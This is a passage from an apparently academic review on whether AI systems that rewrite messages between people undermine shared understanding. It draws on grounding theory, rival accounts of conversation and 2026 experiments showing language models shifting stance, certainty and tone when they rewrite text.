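Distorting the messages alone lowers the value of a reassuring reply by 10 percentage points, and softening the replies alone lowers it by 12. Doing both lowers it by 32, because Ben misunderstands more often and his softened replies are less likely to show it. The conversation seems to Ann to have improved, because she sees 93 reassuring replies instead of 82, but Ben understands 60 messages instead of 80.

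A good system makes Ann slightly too cautious instead. If it raises understanding to 95% and leaves Ben's replies alone, a reassuring reply means a 98% chance that he understood, while Ann estimates 93%. If a system softens replies as heavily as the one above, her estimate is about right only if the system also raises understanding from 80% to about 92%. And if an agent sends Ann the same cheerful reply whatever Ben has understood, she learns nothing from it and should keep her original estimate.

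### Does a relaying agent remove repair altogether?

Abbaschian makes a stronger claim than the one derived here. Abbaschian divides communication into eight layers, from forming an intention to "Regulation and Recovery", where people detect and fix misunderstandings, and claims that an AI agent relaying messages between two others removes this last layer altogether, because nobody in the chain can notice an earlier mistake. That would be a serious loss, since people start a repair about once every 1.4 minutes, according to a survey of twelve languages that the paper cites.

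"Altogether" goes too far. Ann can notice a mistake if the agent passes on Ben's own words and they don't fit what she said. A designer could make the agent pass on questions unchanged, or have it ask Ann what she meant. Events outside the chat can also reveal the mistake, such as Ann's face when the guests arrive. The paper's mathematical model allows for all this because it treats recovery as probabilistic. It also sets two thresholds. The first is how far the two meanings must differ before the listener would act differently or draw a different conclusion. The second is how much evidence people need before they notice, and an agent can make this threshold harder to reach without making it unreachable.

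A more modest claim in the same paper holds up better. Abbaschian says that a channel could produce fewer misunderstandings but catch a smaller share of those that remain, and that it would look like an improvement on any measure that doesn't separate the two. The invented numbers show how this could happen. If a system raises understanding from 80% to 90% but softens replies as before, misunderstandings halve, from 20 in 100 messages to 10, but the number concealed by a reassuring reply rises from 6 to 9. Friends planning a dinner might accept that trade, but a hospital probably shouldn't.

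The paper synthesizes earlier research and provides no experimental evidence for any of this. It describes its remarks about AI agents as implications of its classification, not findings about deployed systems. It works through nine example dialogues, but six are invented or stylized, and one person classified them all. Because the paper builds on Clark's work, its agreement with the prediction here is not independent support.

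### What would erode?

Grounding theory gives only limited support to the claim that rewriting erodes common ground, if that means people lose what they already shared. Clark and Schaefer argue that common ground keeps growing even when people abandon an old assumption, because both know they have abandoned it, and that knowledge is itself common ground. But in the dinner example, Ann and Ben had long shared the belief that she dislikes hosting. After reading "I'd love to host!", Ben decides that she has changed, and Ann doesn't know he thinks so. They lose that piece of common ground through the misunderstanding, but the theory gives no reason to expect them to lose the rest.

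"Erode" might also mean that new common ground fails to form. The theory supports this reading most directly, almost by definition. If Ben never realizes that Ann is reluctant, her reluctance can't become common ground.

Or it might mean that false common ground builds up. The theory does predict this if Ann also sees replies that look like understanding, and one unnoticed misunderstanding makes the next more likely. This meaning best fits the worry that people lose common ground while feeling that they understand each other. But the theory predicts that Ann will believe Ben has understood her, not whether she will feel close to him or how she would score the conversation on a questionnaire.

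### When the theory predicts no harm

Rewriting does no harm to common ground if it preserves what the sender wanted the recipient to understand. Imperfect rewriting can also help when two people share no language. They can establish very little by text on their own, so even a mediocre translator may give them more common ground.

Sender-approved rewriting avoids the hidden mismatch. If Ann reads "I'd love to host!" and sends it anyway, she knows what Ben has read and what he will conclude. Stalnaker allows common ground to include things that people accept for a conversation without believing them, so her keenness can be common ground, like any polite fiction. Ben may be wrong about her feelings, but he and Ann are taking the same things for granted.

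Visible changes help for a similar reason, provided that both people can see both versions and each knows that the other can. If only Ben can open the original, he may find out that Ann is reluctant, but she won't know that he knows. A bare notice that software has edited the message helps less, because it gives Ben a reason to distrust the tone but doesn't show him the original. Disclosure may also discourage repairs. Abbaschian cites an experiment in which people started fewer of them when they knew that an AI agent had produced the words they were answering. But those people were talking to the agent itself, and people may behave differently when an agent rewrites messages between them.

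Open repair limits the damage when a rewrite goes wrong. If questions, corrections and surprise get through unaltered, people have a fair chance of noticing mistakes. In the invented example, this is the difference between 83% and 61%. Clark and Brennan point out that people can also switch to another medium to sort out a problem, so a phone call may be enough.

Finally, the theory requires only understanding that is good enough for the purpose. At Tenerife in 1977, a captain radioed that his plane was "at takeoff", meaning that it had begun its takeoff run, but the controller thought it was waiting at the takeoff position. The plane hit another on the runway, and 583 people died. No machine had changed the captain's words. By contrast, a guest who needs only Ann's address can misjudge her enthusiasm without any harm. Stalnaker calls a context "close enough" to nondefective when the differences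 in what people presuppose don't affect anything that comes up in the conversation. But people can't always tell in advance what will come up. Ann's reluctance may not matter for this dinner, but it may matter a good deal when Ben decides whom to ask for the next one.

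## Would other accounts of conversation predict the same?

The prediction about hidden rewriting rests on Clark's theory, which not everyone who studies conversation accepts. Some psychologists think that listeners rely on common ground much less than Clark supposes. Others explain mutual understanding by automatic imitation, and some philosophers hold that common ground consists of commitments, not beliefs. We can apply each account to the dinner example, in which Ann types "I suppose I could host", Ben reads "I'd love to host!" and he answers "Great, your place then." If they lead to much the same result, the prediction can hold even if Clark's theory is wrong.

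### Listeners who start from their own point of view

Keysar, Barr and colleagues proposed in *Taking Perspective in Conversation* (2000) that listeners sometimes interpret a remark from their own viewpoint and use common ground only afterwards, to correct mistakes. They call this an egocentric heuristic. Suppose a friend sits down at your desk and asks to see "this book", meaning the one lying between you. Your monitor hides another book from her. You may still think of the hidden book first, even though you know she can't see it.

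To test this, they seated a participant and a research assistant on opposite sides of an upright grid with 16 slots. The assistant, following a script, told the participant which objects to move. Some slots were closed on his side. In one arrangement, the participant could see three candles but the assistant could see only the two larger ones, so "the small candle" had to mean the smaller of those two. An eye tracker showed that participants looked at the hidden object about once per trial on average, compared with 0.65 times when the slot held something unrelated, such as a toy monkey. In 23% of trials they reached for the hidden object, and in most of those they picked it up and moved it. Forty other people then did the task after hiding the objects themselves and still reached for the wrong one 20% of the time.

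If listeners are like this, Ann and Ben understood each other less well than they thought even before software rewrote their messages. Ben may want somebody else to host so much that he takes "I suppose I could host" as a plain yes, although they both know that Ann dislikes having people over. The rewrite then does little harm, because he would have missed her reluctance anyway. Ann may also interpret his answer based on what she meant, and psychologists have found that speakers tend to overestimate how well others understand them. In the invented example, the starting figure of 80 messages understood out of 100 would be too high.

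But corrections matter more under the egocentric account. Keysar and colleagues suggest that listeners can be lax because their partners will catch the errors. A director who really needed the candle would see the wrong one move and correct the listener. Ann can't see what Ben has in mind, and if the software also removes the surprise or doubt from his replies, nobody catches the error. So on this account, changing Ann's message should do less harm, but changing Ben's replies should do more.

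It remains unclear how shaky ordinary understanding is. The task made errors likely because the hidden candle fitted the words "small candle" better than the right one did, and Keysar and colleagues doubt that such errors are very likely in normal talk, where speakers adapt what they say to the listener. Their results also can't show whether common ground plays no part at first or only a weak one. Other evidence points to an early role. In *Toward a mechanistic psychology of dialogue*, Pickering and Garrod (2004) describe an experiment by Hanna and colleagues in which listeners looked less at an object when they knew the speaker was unaware of it, from the earliest stages of comprehension, but suspect that the repetitive task taught listeners to do this. *Probabilistic weighting of perspectives in dyadic communication* supports a middle position, in which people consider both perspectives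 but can give their own more weight.

Clark's theory is compatible with much of this, because it describes what two people achieve over several turns, whereas the eye tracker recorded what one listener did in a few seconds. Even if Ben's first thought is egocentric, the two of them can still sort out the offer afterwards, provided their messages get through. He also has more time than the people with the candles. In another experiment, speakers ignored what their listener could see when they were hurried, but often took it into account when they weren't.

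### Partners who converge by echoing each other

Pickering and Garrod agree that people don't routinely keep track of what their partner believes. In their interactive alignment account, conversation works mainly by priming, which means that hearing a word or sentence structure makes a person more likely to use it next. Dutch speakers who were asked the equivalent of "At what time do you close?" tended to answer "At five o'clock", while "What time do you close?" tended to get "Five o'clock". Because similar wording encourages similar interpretations, the two people's mental pictures of the situation also converge. Pickering and Garrod call the overlap between these pictures implicit common ground. In their view, people work out what they mutually believe mainly when something has gone wrong.

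A rewriter can block this process. Without it, Ben might have replied "If you could host, that would be great", repeating Ann's "could" and picking up some of her hesitation. Instead, he reads "love" in the rewritten message and replies "We'd love that!" Ann takes the enthusiasm for his own and may start to write that way too, so both gradually adapt to the software.

A rewriter can also make two people's wording match when their understanding doesn't. Suppose it turns Ben's "Great, your place then" into "Great that you could host". Ann sees her own word in the reply, but Ben still thinks she is eager to host. Pickering and Garrod recognize that alignment can be superficial, as when two people both talk about "John" without realizing that they mean different Johns. Those two people at least chose the same word themselves, whereas the rewriter chose Ben's, so the match doesn't even show that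 Ben read Ann's word.

Repair needs no reasoning about beliefs in this account either. The listener checks whether the remark makes sense given his own picture of the situation, and if it doesn't, he rephrases it and returns it to the speaker to sort out. In one recorded game, two players describing positions in a maze both said "two along", but one was counting boxes and the other the links between them. They needed 49 utterances to agree on one player's position. "I'd love to host!" will pass Ben's check unless he already thinks Ann hates hosting, and if he does query it, his query still has to reach her. This account therefore predicts the same outcome as Clark's theory.

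Software that consistently used one vocabulary for both people would prime them with the same words, so they might even converge faster than they would on their own. This could help two people who need a single name for each row of a maze, as long as the software correctly identified which row each of them meant.

Interactive alignment applies best to live speech. Pickering and Garrod think its automatic mechanisms are absent from writing that lacks regular feedback, so the account is more relevant to translated phone calls than to email, with text chat somewhere in between.

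Brennan and Metzing (2004) replied for Clark's side in *Two steps forward, one step back*, emphasizing partner-specific effects, the ways people adapt to the particular person they are talking to. In studies by Clark and his colleagues, for example, speakers changed the names they had settled on for objects when they got a new partner. An agreement with the previous partner explains this more readily than priming alone, since the old name was still fresh in the speaker's mind.

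### Is Ann bound by words she never saw?

The philosopher Bart Geurts, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on common ground, treats it partly as a matter of commitments. A passenger who gets into a taxi is committed to paying, and the driver to driving, whatever either is thinking. Talk also creates commitments. If Fred tells Barney that he saw a squirrel on the roof and Barney goes along with it, each owes it to the other to treat this as true. If Barney answers that he has never seen a squirrel in the neighbourhood, he accepts only that Fred is committed to the claim.

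Geurts adds a principle of acceptance. Write C*xy*(*p*) for "*x* is committed to *y* to the truth of *p*". The principle is:

If C*xy*(*p*), then C*yx*(C*xy*(*p*)).

Fred has no commitment to Wilma unless she accepts that he has it. If he says "I'll mow the lawn" and she tells him he must be joking, she can't hold him to it later.

Ann offers to host in both versions of her message, and she saw "Great, your place then" and didn't correct it, so Ben can fairly expect dinner at her place. The versions differ in how willing she is. Ben never saw her reluctance, so he can't have accepted it, and by Geurts's principle it isn't common ground. He did accept her keenness, but the principle makes acceptance necessary for a commitment, not sufficient. Ann would also have had to undertake the commitment, and she didn't. On this reading, neither her reluctance nor her keenness is common ground, as Clark's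 theory also implies.

On another reading, Ann could be bound by "I'd love to host!" after all, particularly if she chose to use the software. *Intention and commitment in speech acts* (Harris 2019), a critique of Geurts, quotes Geurts's view that a person can be committed "without suspecting that he is thus committed". Buchanan and Schiller would base such commitments on a general notion of responsibility for what one does. That would probably excuse Ann if she knew nothing about the rewriting, but it's less clear that it would if she had switched it on herself.

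*Commitment and communication* (2020) found in three studies of promises that people hold speakers to what they meant, not just to what they said. This favours Ann once Ben finds out what she meant, but until then he can judge her meaning only from a sentence she didn't write. The studies also didn't examine cases where the message received differs from the message sent.

Harris doubts that commitments people don't know about could have much effect. He imagines someone who commits himself to one thing, but then comes to share a delusion with his listener that he committed himself to the opposite. They will act on that belief, and the real commitment will make no difference. Likewise, even if Ann were committed to being keen, she would go on behaving like a reluctant host. Harris would define her speech act by what she intended, so that she made a reluctant offer and Ben misunderstood it.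 That seems the more natural description, and Ann and Ben's beliefs are a better guide than their commitments to what they will do next.

Commitments do help explain blame, which Clark's theory mostly leaves aside. Geurts defines commitment so that someone who relies on one may hold the person who made it responsible if it turns out false. Suppose Ben turned down his sister's offer to host because Ann sounded so eager, and Ann then backs out. Ben will feel let down, and Ann will feel that she never promised much. Blame is a more serious matter for separated parents when one answers "ok" to a pickup time and the other reads it as giving in to a threat. Geurts expects mutual beliefs and mutual commitments to go together by default, but hidden rewriting can produce one without the other.

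### When have two people grounded something?

Traum accepts the idea of grounding but thinks that Clark and Schaefer's model can't be used during a conversation. Suppose one person says "Move the boxcar to Corning", adds "and load it with oranges", and the partner says "ok". Clark and Schaefer would count the two instructions as one presentation. If the partner had said "ok" after each instruction, they would count two. When the speaker has said only "Move the boxcar to Corning", nobody can tell which it will be. The model can therefore classify the parts of a finished transcript, but it gives little help to a person or program deciding what to do next.

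Traum's alternative classifies each utterance as it occurs by its function, such as starting a new unit, acknowledging one, repairing one or requesting a repair. The unit has a definite status after every utterance, but "grounded" is only the current best guess, and a later repair can reopen the unit.

Suppose Ann offers to host, Ben asks whether she really wants to, and the system turns his question into a thank-you. Ben has requested a repair and is waiting for it, but Ann has received an acknowledgment and takes her offer to be grounded. Researchers could count how often a system turns repair requests into acknowledgments.

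Traum admits that they would sometimes have trouble deciding. A person who repeats an address may be confirming it, correcting it or asking about it, and a system that shortens the repetition to "Got it" has guessed that it was a confirmation. His model also has only two degrees of grounding, and it fits some media badly. In spoken planning conversations, over 93% of substantive turns got a grounding response, but only 41% of communications did in a mystery-solving task done through typed messages and a shared whiteboard. When replies are that sparse, Ann can learn little from silence and has to rely more on the few replies she gets.

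Cahn and Brennan (1999) answer the complaint about timing from Clark's side. In *A Psychological Model of Grounding and Repair in Dialog*, they rework the contribution model so that a program can build it up turn by turn, as a participant might. Their method combines both people's turns into one coherent representation. A hidden rewriter would make that impossible, because Ann and Ben would have seen different turns. Traum concedes, in *On Clark and Schaefer's Contribution Model and its applicability to Human-Computer Collaboration*, that nobody intended the original model for designing systems. His criticism has little effect on the prediction about Ann, who only has to judge from Ben's reply whether he understood her. It matters more to a designer who wants software to leave repairs alone, because the software would have to recognize a repair as it happens.

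### What would tell the accounts apart?

Under all these accounts, Ann and Ben could come away with different ideas of her offer, and little would alert them if the software also smoothed Ben's replies. An experiment that found this would support the prediction but wouldn't show that Clark's explanation is the right one.

To separate Clark's theory from the egocentric account, an experimenter could tell Ben something that contradicts the rewrite, such as that Ann hates hosting. The experimenter would vary whether Ben knows this without Ann's knowledge or they both know that they share it. Clark's theory suggests that Ben will question "I'd love to host!" more readily when the fact is common ground. A purely egocentric listener would react the same way in both cases.

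Interactive alignment needs a different test. After Ben has picked up a word from Ann's messages, the experimenter could tell him that the software had put it there. He should tend to keep using the word if he was only being primed, but if he was using it because he thought he and Ann had agreed on it, he would no longer have that reason to use it.

Traum warns that mutual belief is hard to test because many results would look the same if people had only a one-sided understanding. An experimenter would need to ask Ben both what he understood and what he thinks Ann believes he understood.

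Whether Ann is bound is a question about what she owes Ben, so measuring understanding won't settle it. Researchers could still study how people judge it by showing them both versions of the message and asking whether Ann may back out of the dinner, and whether it matters that she turned the software on.

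## Do language models change what a message means when they rewrite it?

The predicted misunderstandings between Ann and Ben arise only if rewriting changes the meaning, which was an assumption in the example with invented numbers. Experiments from 2026 show that language models often change opinions, certainty and tone, even when instructed to preserve them. How much they change depends heavily on the model and the request. Most of these experiments compare one text with another and don't test what a recipient understood, so they support only the first step of the argument, that rewriting changes the meaning.

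### Opinions that shift without changing sides

Tsirtsis and colleagues made up the post about AI in education that lost its "might", but they also tested real texts. They gave nine models human writing on 13 contested topics, including abortion, gun control and nuclear energy. They asked the models to improve Twitter posts in one task and to draft a post from a one-sentence argument in the other. They told the models to preserve the voice and meaning of the original.

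To measure any change, the researchers scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favor). For each topic, they built five classifiers, programs that estimate whether a text resembles human writing in favor or against. The score is the average of the five estimates, weighted toward the more accurate classifiers. A rewrite that moves a post from 0.6 to 0.8 leaves it on the same side but makes it more typical of that side.

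The main analysis of the improved posts covers only rewrites that stayed on the original side of 0.5, because a user would be unlikely to publish a post that contradicted their view. This excludes the worst changes, but the results were similar when they were included. Google's Gemma 3 12B shifted posts towards "in favor" on every topic except atheism, where it shifted them towards "against". The other models shifted posts in much the same way, though a few combinations of model and topic showed no clear bias.

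Shifting every post in the same direction affects the two sides differently. If a model makes every post on feminism sound more favorable, opponents will seem less opposed than they are, and supporters more supportive. A supporter who reads an opponent's post will then underestimate how far apart they are, while an opponent who reads a supporter's post will overestimate it.

The bias partly matched the opinions the models gave when the researchers asked them for a statement on each topic, with a correlation of 0.41. A correlation of that size means the stated opinions account for about a sixth of the variation in bias. Atheism was an exception, as the models' statements about it were favorable but their rewrites tended to make posts about it less favorable. A model's stated opinions are therefore a poor guide to how it will change other people's messages.

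This study didn't have people read the rewrites, so it can't show whether readers would notice a shift of a given size. But the scores seem to track opinion, since telling a model to take a more conservative viewpoint weakened its bias in favor of abortion and could reverse it.

The researchers also built a mathematical model of a social network in which people adjust their opinions to the rewritten posts they read. In simulations, the average opinion moved by up to 8.9 times the bias that a single round of rewriting introduced.

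### From a stance to an argument and back

In *Stance Drift*, Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026) simulated a sender who has a model write a message and a recipient who has a model summarize it. They gave a model a proposition, such as "We should increase fuel tax", and one of five stances from "Agree strongly" to "Disagree strongly". The model wrote an argument of up to 100 words for that stance. A second copy of the model, given only the proposition and the argument, then chose which of the five stances the argument expressed.

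They repeated this 100 times for each stance on each of 112 propositions, with nine models. The stance preservation rate is the share of trials in which the second copy recovers the original stance, averaged over all five stances and all propositions. A perfect pair would score 1, and random guessing would score 0.2. With the default prompts, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored highest, at 0.686, and its newer GPT-5.4 scored 0.593.

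Strong and mild views survived at very different rates, which can't be seen from the average. The table shows how often GPT-5.4 preserved each stance, first with the default prompts and then with the best fix Liu and colleagues tried. That fix had the model check its work as an impartial reviewer would and spend more effort on reasoning.

| Starting stance | Default prompts | With review and more reasoning |
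|---|---|---|
| Agree strongly | 99.6% | 96.1% |
| Agree | 14.7% | 72.2% |
| Neutral | 70.3% | 60.7% |
| Disagree | 13.6% | 66.6% |
| Disagree strongly | 98.2% | 91.8% |
| Average | 59.3% | 77.5% |

Suppose Ann mildly agrees with a proposition and Ben mildly disagrees, and each sends the other an argument through this process. If the two messages drift independently, the chance that both stances arrive intact is:

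0.147 × 0.136 ≈ 0.02

The chance that an exchange goes right on both sides is about 2%. With review and more reasoning, it rises to about 48% (0.722 × 0.666), so roughly half of such exchanges still go wrong on at least one side.

Most of the drift was towards the extremes. By default, "Agree" became "Agree strongly" 78% of the time, and "Disagree" became "Disagree strongly" 86% of the time. On the same assumption of independence, in about two thirds of their exchanges Ann and Ben would each conclude that the other held a strong view on the opposite side. The result would be false disagreement, because they would think they were further apart than they are. This hardly fits the worry that people will feel understood when they aren't, since two people who mildly disagree are more likely to come away from such an exchange annoyed.

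There are several reasons not to apply these figures directly to rewritten messages. The process starts from a label, so there is no original message to preserve. Ann's own words would give the model much more information than the label "Agree" does. It is also hard to argue for a view in 100 words without sounding convinced, and Liu and colleagues didn't test whether people asked to write the same arguments would do better.

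It also matters whether a person or a model reads the argument. In a small follow-up, nine people read 100 of GPT-5.4's arguments about whether the use of AI should be abandoned. Most of them read each of the 20 arguments written for "Disagree" as plain disagreement, but GPT-5.4 read every one as strong disagreement. The exaggeration came from the model's reading, so it would have disappeared if Ben had read the argument himself. The arguments for "Agree" were themselves faulty. One began "AI should not be abandoned, but its use should be approached carefully", and most of the human readers took each of the 20 as disagreement. The follow-up covered only one proposition, and an awkward one, because agreeing with it means arguing against AI.

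Finally, a one-step change on a five-point scale may not matter. Ben will probably sign a petition whether he answers "Agree" or "Agree strongly", so Ann can ignore the difference if she only wants to know whether he will sign. But if they are looking for a compromise, the difference helps her judge how far he is likely to move. The stance preservation rate counts every change as a failure, whatever the purpose.

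### What human readers conclude

*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) uses human readers, which the other two studies mostly lack. In the main study, 1,501 British adults each wrote paragraphs giving their opinions on three political proposals. A model then produced its own version from the writer's paragraph, from bullet points or from only a rating of agreement. The writers could edit this version until it reflected their view. Another 10,017 people rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved.

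On a 100-point scale, readers rated the writers of the AI-assisted versions 7.8 points more confident and 4.5 points more extreme, and saw 3.7 points less anger. Across the 20 qualities rated on this scale, the average change was 10.5 points when the model started from a bare rating, but 6.0 when it improved a full paragraph and 4.8 when it rewrote one. This supports the criticism that Liu and colleagues' design overstates the problem for ordinary rewriting, though it also shows that starting from the person's own words doesn't remove the problem.

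The effect was greatest for people who had sounded unsure. Writers whose own paragraphs ranked near the bottom for confidence gained 18.3 points, while those near the top gained only 2.6. Rewriting is therefore likely to remove the most hesitation from messages like Ann's "I suppose I could host".

These writers had approved what readers saw, although they edited the AI version only 23% of the time. They also preferred it to their own paragraph 63% of the time, and about half of those who did said it reflected their opinion better. So "distorts" may not always be accurate. The researchers compared readers' impressions of the two paragraphs, and a writer's own hesitant paragraph may have understated a firm opinion. But most writers said they wouldn't want AI to make their views seem more extreme, so at least some of the change was unwelcome.

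In a later experiment, the researchers tried to stop models from exaggerating people's views. Instructing the models to preserve the writer's stance made no reliable difference. Generating several versions and choosing the one predicted to stay closest to the writer's stance cut the exaggeration from 7.4 points to 3.4. However, the share of writers who preferred the AI version to their own fell from 59% to 49%. The more faithful versions also made writers seem less confident and less clear, qualities they had liked in the earlier versions. A company that chooses its system by what users prefer will therefore tend to choose a less faithful one.

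### Hedges and commitment

Words like "may", "perhaps" and "I suppose" show how strongly a speaker commits to a statement. A rewrite can drop these words while keeping every fact. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a radiology report that mentions chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for what an X-ray shows. A small model's paraphrase presents the disease as the cause. A doctor who read only the paraphrase might start treating the disease.

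In one study, five models paraphrased sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. Between 38% and 64% of the paraphrased scientific findings were either more certain or less certain than the original. When the models rewrote the findings as newspaper copy, the figure reached 75%. Journalists' versions of the same findings changed the certainty 24% of the time, but this is only a rough comparison because they wrote under different conditions. The rates were lower for the radiology sentences, at 13% to 38%. Most models raised certainty one and a half to two times as often as they lowered it.

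A language model judged which sentence in each pair was more certain. Belem and colleagues checked its judgments against those of 129 people and found that it matched the group's average better than a typical member did. But the people agreed only weakly with each other, so a recipient might not notice a difference that the study counted.

Larger models did somewhat better on the newspaper task in some families, but none was close to reliable. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 56% of the findings and Gemini 3.5 Flash changed 70%. GPT-5.4 changed 46%, but only 15% became more certain, so it mostly weakened claims. So a recipient who knows a model has rewritten a message can't correct for it by assuming the sender was less sure than she sounds.

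Telling the models to keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported and preserve the certainty reduced the share of paraphrases that changed only from 51% to 40%. The remaining errors were about as likely to go up as down. They would tend to cancel out in an average over thousands of messages, but not for Ben, who reads one message from Ann.

Even when asked only to correct grammar, a language model can change what the writer commits to. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had models revise student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars, using an expert's feedback. One student had written that the perks do not outweigh the cons, so "perhaps America is not ready". Claude Haiku, asked to fix only the grammar, dropped the "perhaps". It also swapped the two sides of the comparison, so the drawbacks no longer outweigh the benefits, which is a reason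 against the sentence's own conclusion.

But in an experiment in the same paper, 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness, and those who had a model write much of the text produced nearly 70% more essays that took neither side. Participants chose how much to use the model, so people with weaker opinions may have relied on it more. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that AI always pushes people towards stronger statements.

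In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that how much a model weakens a writer's claims depends heavily on what it is asked to do. They had newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, rewrite 77 paragraphs from computer science papers written before ChatGPT. When asked only to polish, the models softened 3% to 11% of the claims and added no more unsupported caveats than the original writers had. When asked for a paragraph that would hold up under peer review, GPT-6 Astra softened 38% of the claims and retracted another 7.9%, while Claude Opus 5.5 softened 12% and retracted almost none.

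Some of this caution was justified. Two doctoral students compared a sample of GPT-6 Astra's changes with the full papers and found that its retractions mostly corrected overstated claims or explanations, but they judged most of the added caveats redundant. A few human readers thought the authors sounded less certain in the cautious versions than in the polished ones. Correcting an overstatement helps the reader of a scientific paper, but in a private message it would give the recipient a wrong idea of how strongly the sender feels.

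The low figures for polishing are the best evidence that current models can leave a person's commitments mostly unchanged. The figures include only claims that became weaker, so polishing may have made other claims stronger.

### Tone

Belem and Liao worked with formal prose. In *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, Chen and Chen (2026) used tweets, online comments and requests, which are closer to everyday messages. They used a prompt that people might really type: "Please polish this message before I send it. Keep its meaning." They then tested how well another model could rank the polished messages by qualities such as politeness and hostility, using people's ratings of the originals as the standard.

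The four models tested differed widely. After polishing by Llama 3.1 8B, the reader model kept only 42% of its accuracy in ranking messages by toxicity, and 67% for politeness. After polishing by Qwen3 14B, it kept at least 94% on every quality. All four models preserved irony, topic and whether a message was positive or negative almost intact. In one example, Llama turned the hostile comment "some drunk moron will start another one soon" into a remark that another incident was only a matter of time. The reader model then rated this rewrite as milder than the polished version of a comment that had been only slightly dismissive.

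The amount of rewording alone doesn't explain the loss. Translating the messages into German and back changed 21% of the words but kept 92% of the accuracy for toxicity. Polishing does more damage because it targets the words that express hostility. Llama removed swearing from 82% of the messages that contained it, and removed repeated punctuation from 84% of the messages that had it.

A reader can't easily undo this. When a reader model was told that AI had polished the message and was asked to judge what the writer originally felt, it recovered only 6% of the lost accuracy for toxicity. Training the model on polished messages recovered 39%. The rest was lost because messages that differed widely in hostility had become nearly identical. If human readers are in the same position, a notice that software has edited a message won't help Ben much in recovering Ann's tone. But Chen and Chen didn't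 test human readers, and their polishing models were small.

As with Alice's anger in the calm political discussion, removing hostility changes a message's meaning only if the sender wanted to convey that hostility. A sender who asks for polish probably didn't, but autonomous rewriting happens without a request, so the sender may have wanted the hostility to show. Polishing can also add feelings. Llama's versions of calm messages sounded more distressed than the originals, which could worry a friend for no reason.

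*Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs* (2026) found a similar change in workplace emails that people wrote while playing a game. When a model rewrote the emails, they became more formal and empathetic, and the curt and dismissive ones changed most. Some players had been curt because repeated failures annoyed them, and a colleague might have wanted to know about that annoyance.

None of these experiments used private messages between people who know each other. Friends and relatives can often tell when a message doesn't sound like its sender. But they leave more unsaid, so an "I suppose" may be the only sign that Ann would rather not host.

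## What happens to shared reference when an intermediary changes wording or hides repairs?

Psychologists often study understanding through reference, which means using words to pick out a particular thing for somebody else, because the result is easy to score. The experimenter knows which thing the speaker meant and can see which one the partner chose. It is much easier to score whether Ben has picked up the card Ann was describing than whether he has understood how reluctant she is. In a few of these experiments, software changed the messages on the way. Unlike the experiments on rewritten posts and essays, they test whether an intermediary interferes with the checking and naming through which two people come to mean the same thing.

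### How two people settle on a name

Brennan, in *Processes that Shape Conversation and their Implications for Computational Linguistics*, quotes an exchange from a card-matching task like the tangram experiment. The director struggles to describe one picture, mentioning a diagonal square, a triangle and something "glass shaped" before saying it's almost like a person. The matcher suggests "like a monk praying or something", and she agrees. In the next round, "that monk praying" is enough to identify the picture, and later "the monk" is enough.

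The name came from the matcher, who didn't know which picture was the right one. It was also specific to that pair, since 24 pairs discussed the same picture and ended up with nearly 24 different ways of seeing it. Once two people have agreed on a name, they tend to keep it even when a shorter one would do. For example, they go on saying "pennyloafer" after the other shoes have gone from the set. Brennan reports that native English speakers would even call a rocking chair "the chair in which I shake my body" because they had settled on that phrase with a partner who was still learning English. Almost any writing assistant would correct the phrase, replacing the one expression that both people were sure of.

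In the tangram experiment by Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, pairs put more effort into establishing references in early rounds than in later ones. The simplest exchange, in which the director names a figure and the matcher accepts it at once, accounted for 18% of placements in the first round, 55% in the second and 84% in the sixth. Matchers asked for more description in 36% of first-round placements, sometimes just by repeating a phrase as a question, such as "Putting a shoe on?" Directors corrected themselves 85 times in the first round and 6 times in the last.

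An intermediary that removes questions and corrections could therefore do harm mostly at the start, when people are still working out what they mean. One that changes the words can also cause trouble later, when a short name works only because both people remember agreeing on it.

Even after the matcher has the right idea, the pair has to establish that he has. In another of Brennan's experiments, a director described a spot on a map and the matcher parked a car icon there. The icon usually moved quickly towards the spot and then hovered before the matcher parked it. It hovered for much less time when the director could see it, because she could tell at once that he had found the place. Clark and Krych, in *Speaking while monitoring addressees for understanding*, similarly found that pairs building Lego models were much slower when the director couldn't see what the builder was doing.

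### Listeners who hear everything but can't ask

In a 1989 study, Michael Schober and Clark compared matchers with overhearers, who listen to the conversation and try to pick out the same figures but can't speak. *It Couldn't Help But Overhear* (2024), a paper on how computer models learn from recorded dialogue, describes matchers as actively constructing an understanding and overhearers as passively consuming the result.

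Overhearers in such experiments identify fewer figures than the original matchers. They do better if they hear the whole game than if they start listening in the third round, when the pair may already have names for the figures. But even overhearers who hear everything are at a disadvantage, because the director moves on when the matcher is ready, even if an overhearer is still puzzled by "the monk" and cannot ask what it means.

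Someone whose questions a system removes is in a position similar to the overhearer's. The messages are still meant for her, so the sender will choose words that suit her. But the overhearer hears the original words and knows that he can't ask questions, while she believes she has asked hers even when the system has changed it to "Lovely, thank you!"

Overhearers, working from words alone, perform far better than chance and can often identify the right figure even when the partners are trying to hide it from them. So if an intermediary blocked every question, people would probably make more mistakes, but they would still understand many of the messages.

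### Software that exposed people's corrections

Mills and Redeker (2023), in *Self-Repair Increases Referential Coordination*, used an intermediary that did the opposite of polishing messages. Pairs of Dutch-speaking students in separate rooms solved 12 mazes together, with five minutes for each, talking only through a chat program. Gates blocked each student's path. To open them, a student had to guide the partner onto squares that only that student could see marked, so the pairs had to describe positions to each other repeatedly.

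The chat program recorded what the students typed before they pressed Enter. If someone typed "On the top square" and then changed "square" to "row", the partner might receive "On the top square umm I meant row." The sender saw only the clean version. The software rewrote messages in both directions on its own, leaving each student at least five turns between changes. Mills and Healey's *A Dialogue Experimentation Toolkit* explains that showing the altered turn only to the other person lets researchers intervene without the participants noticing.

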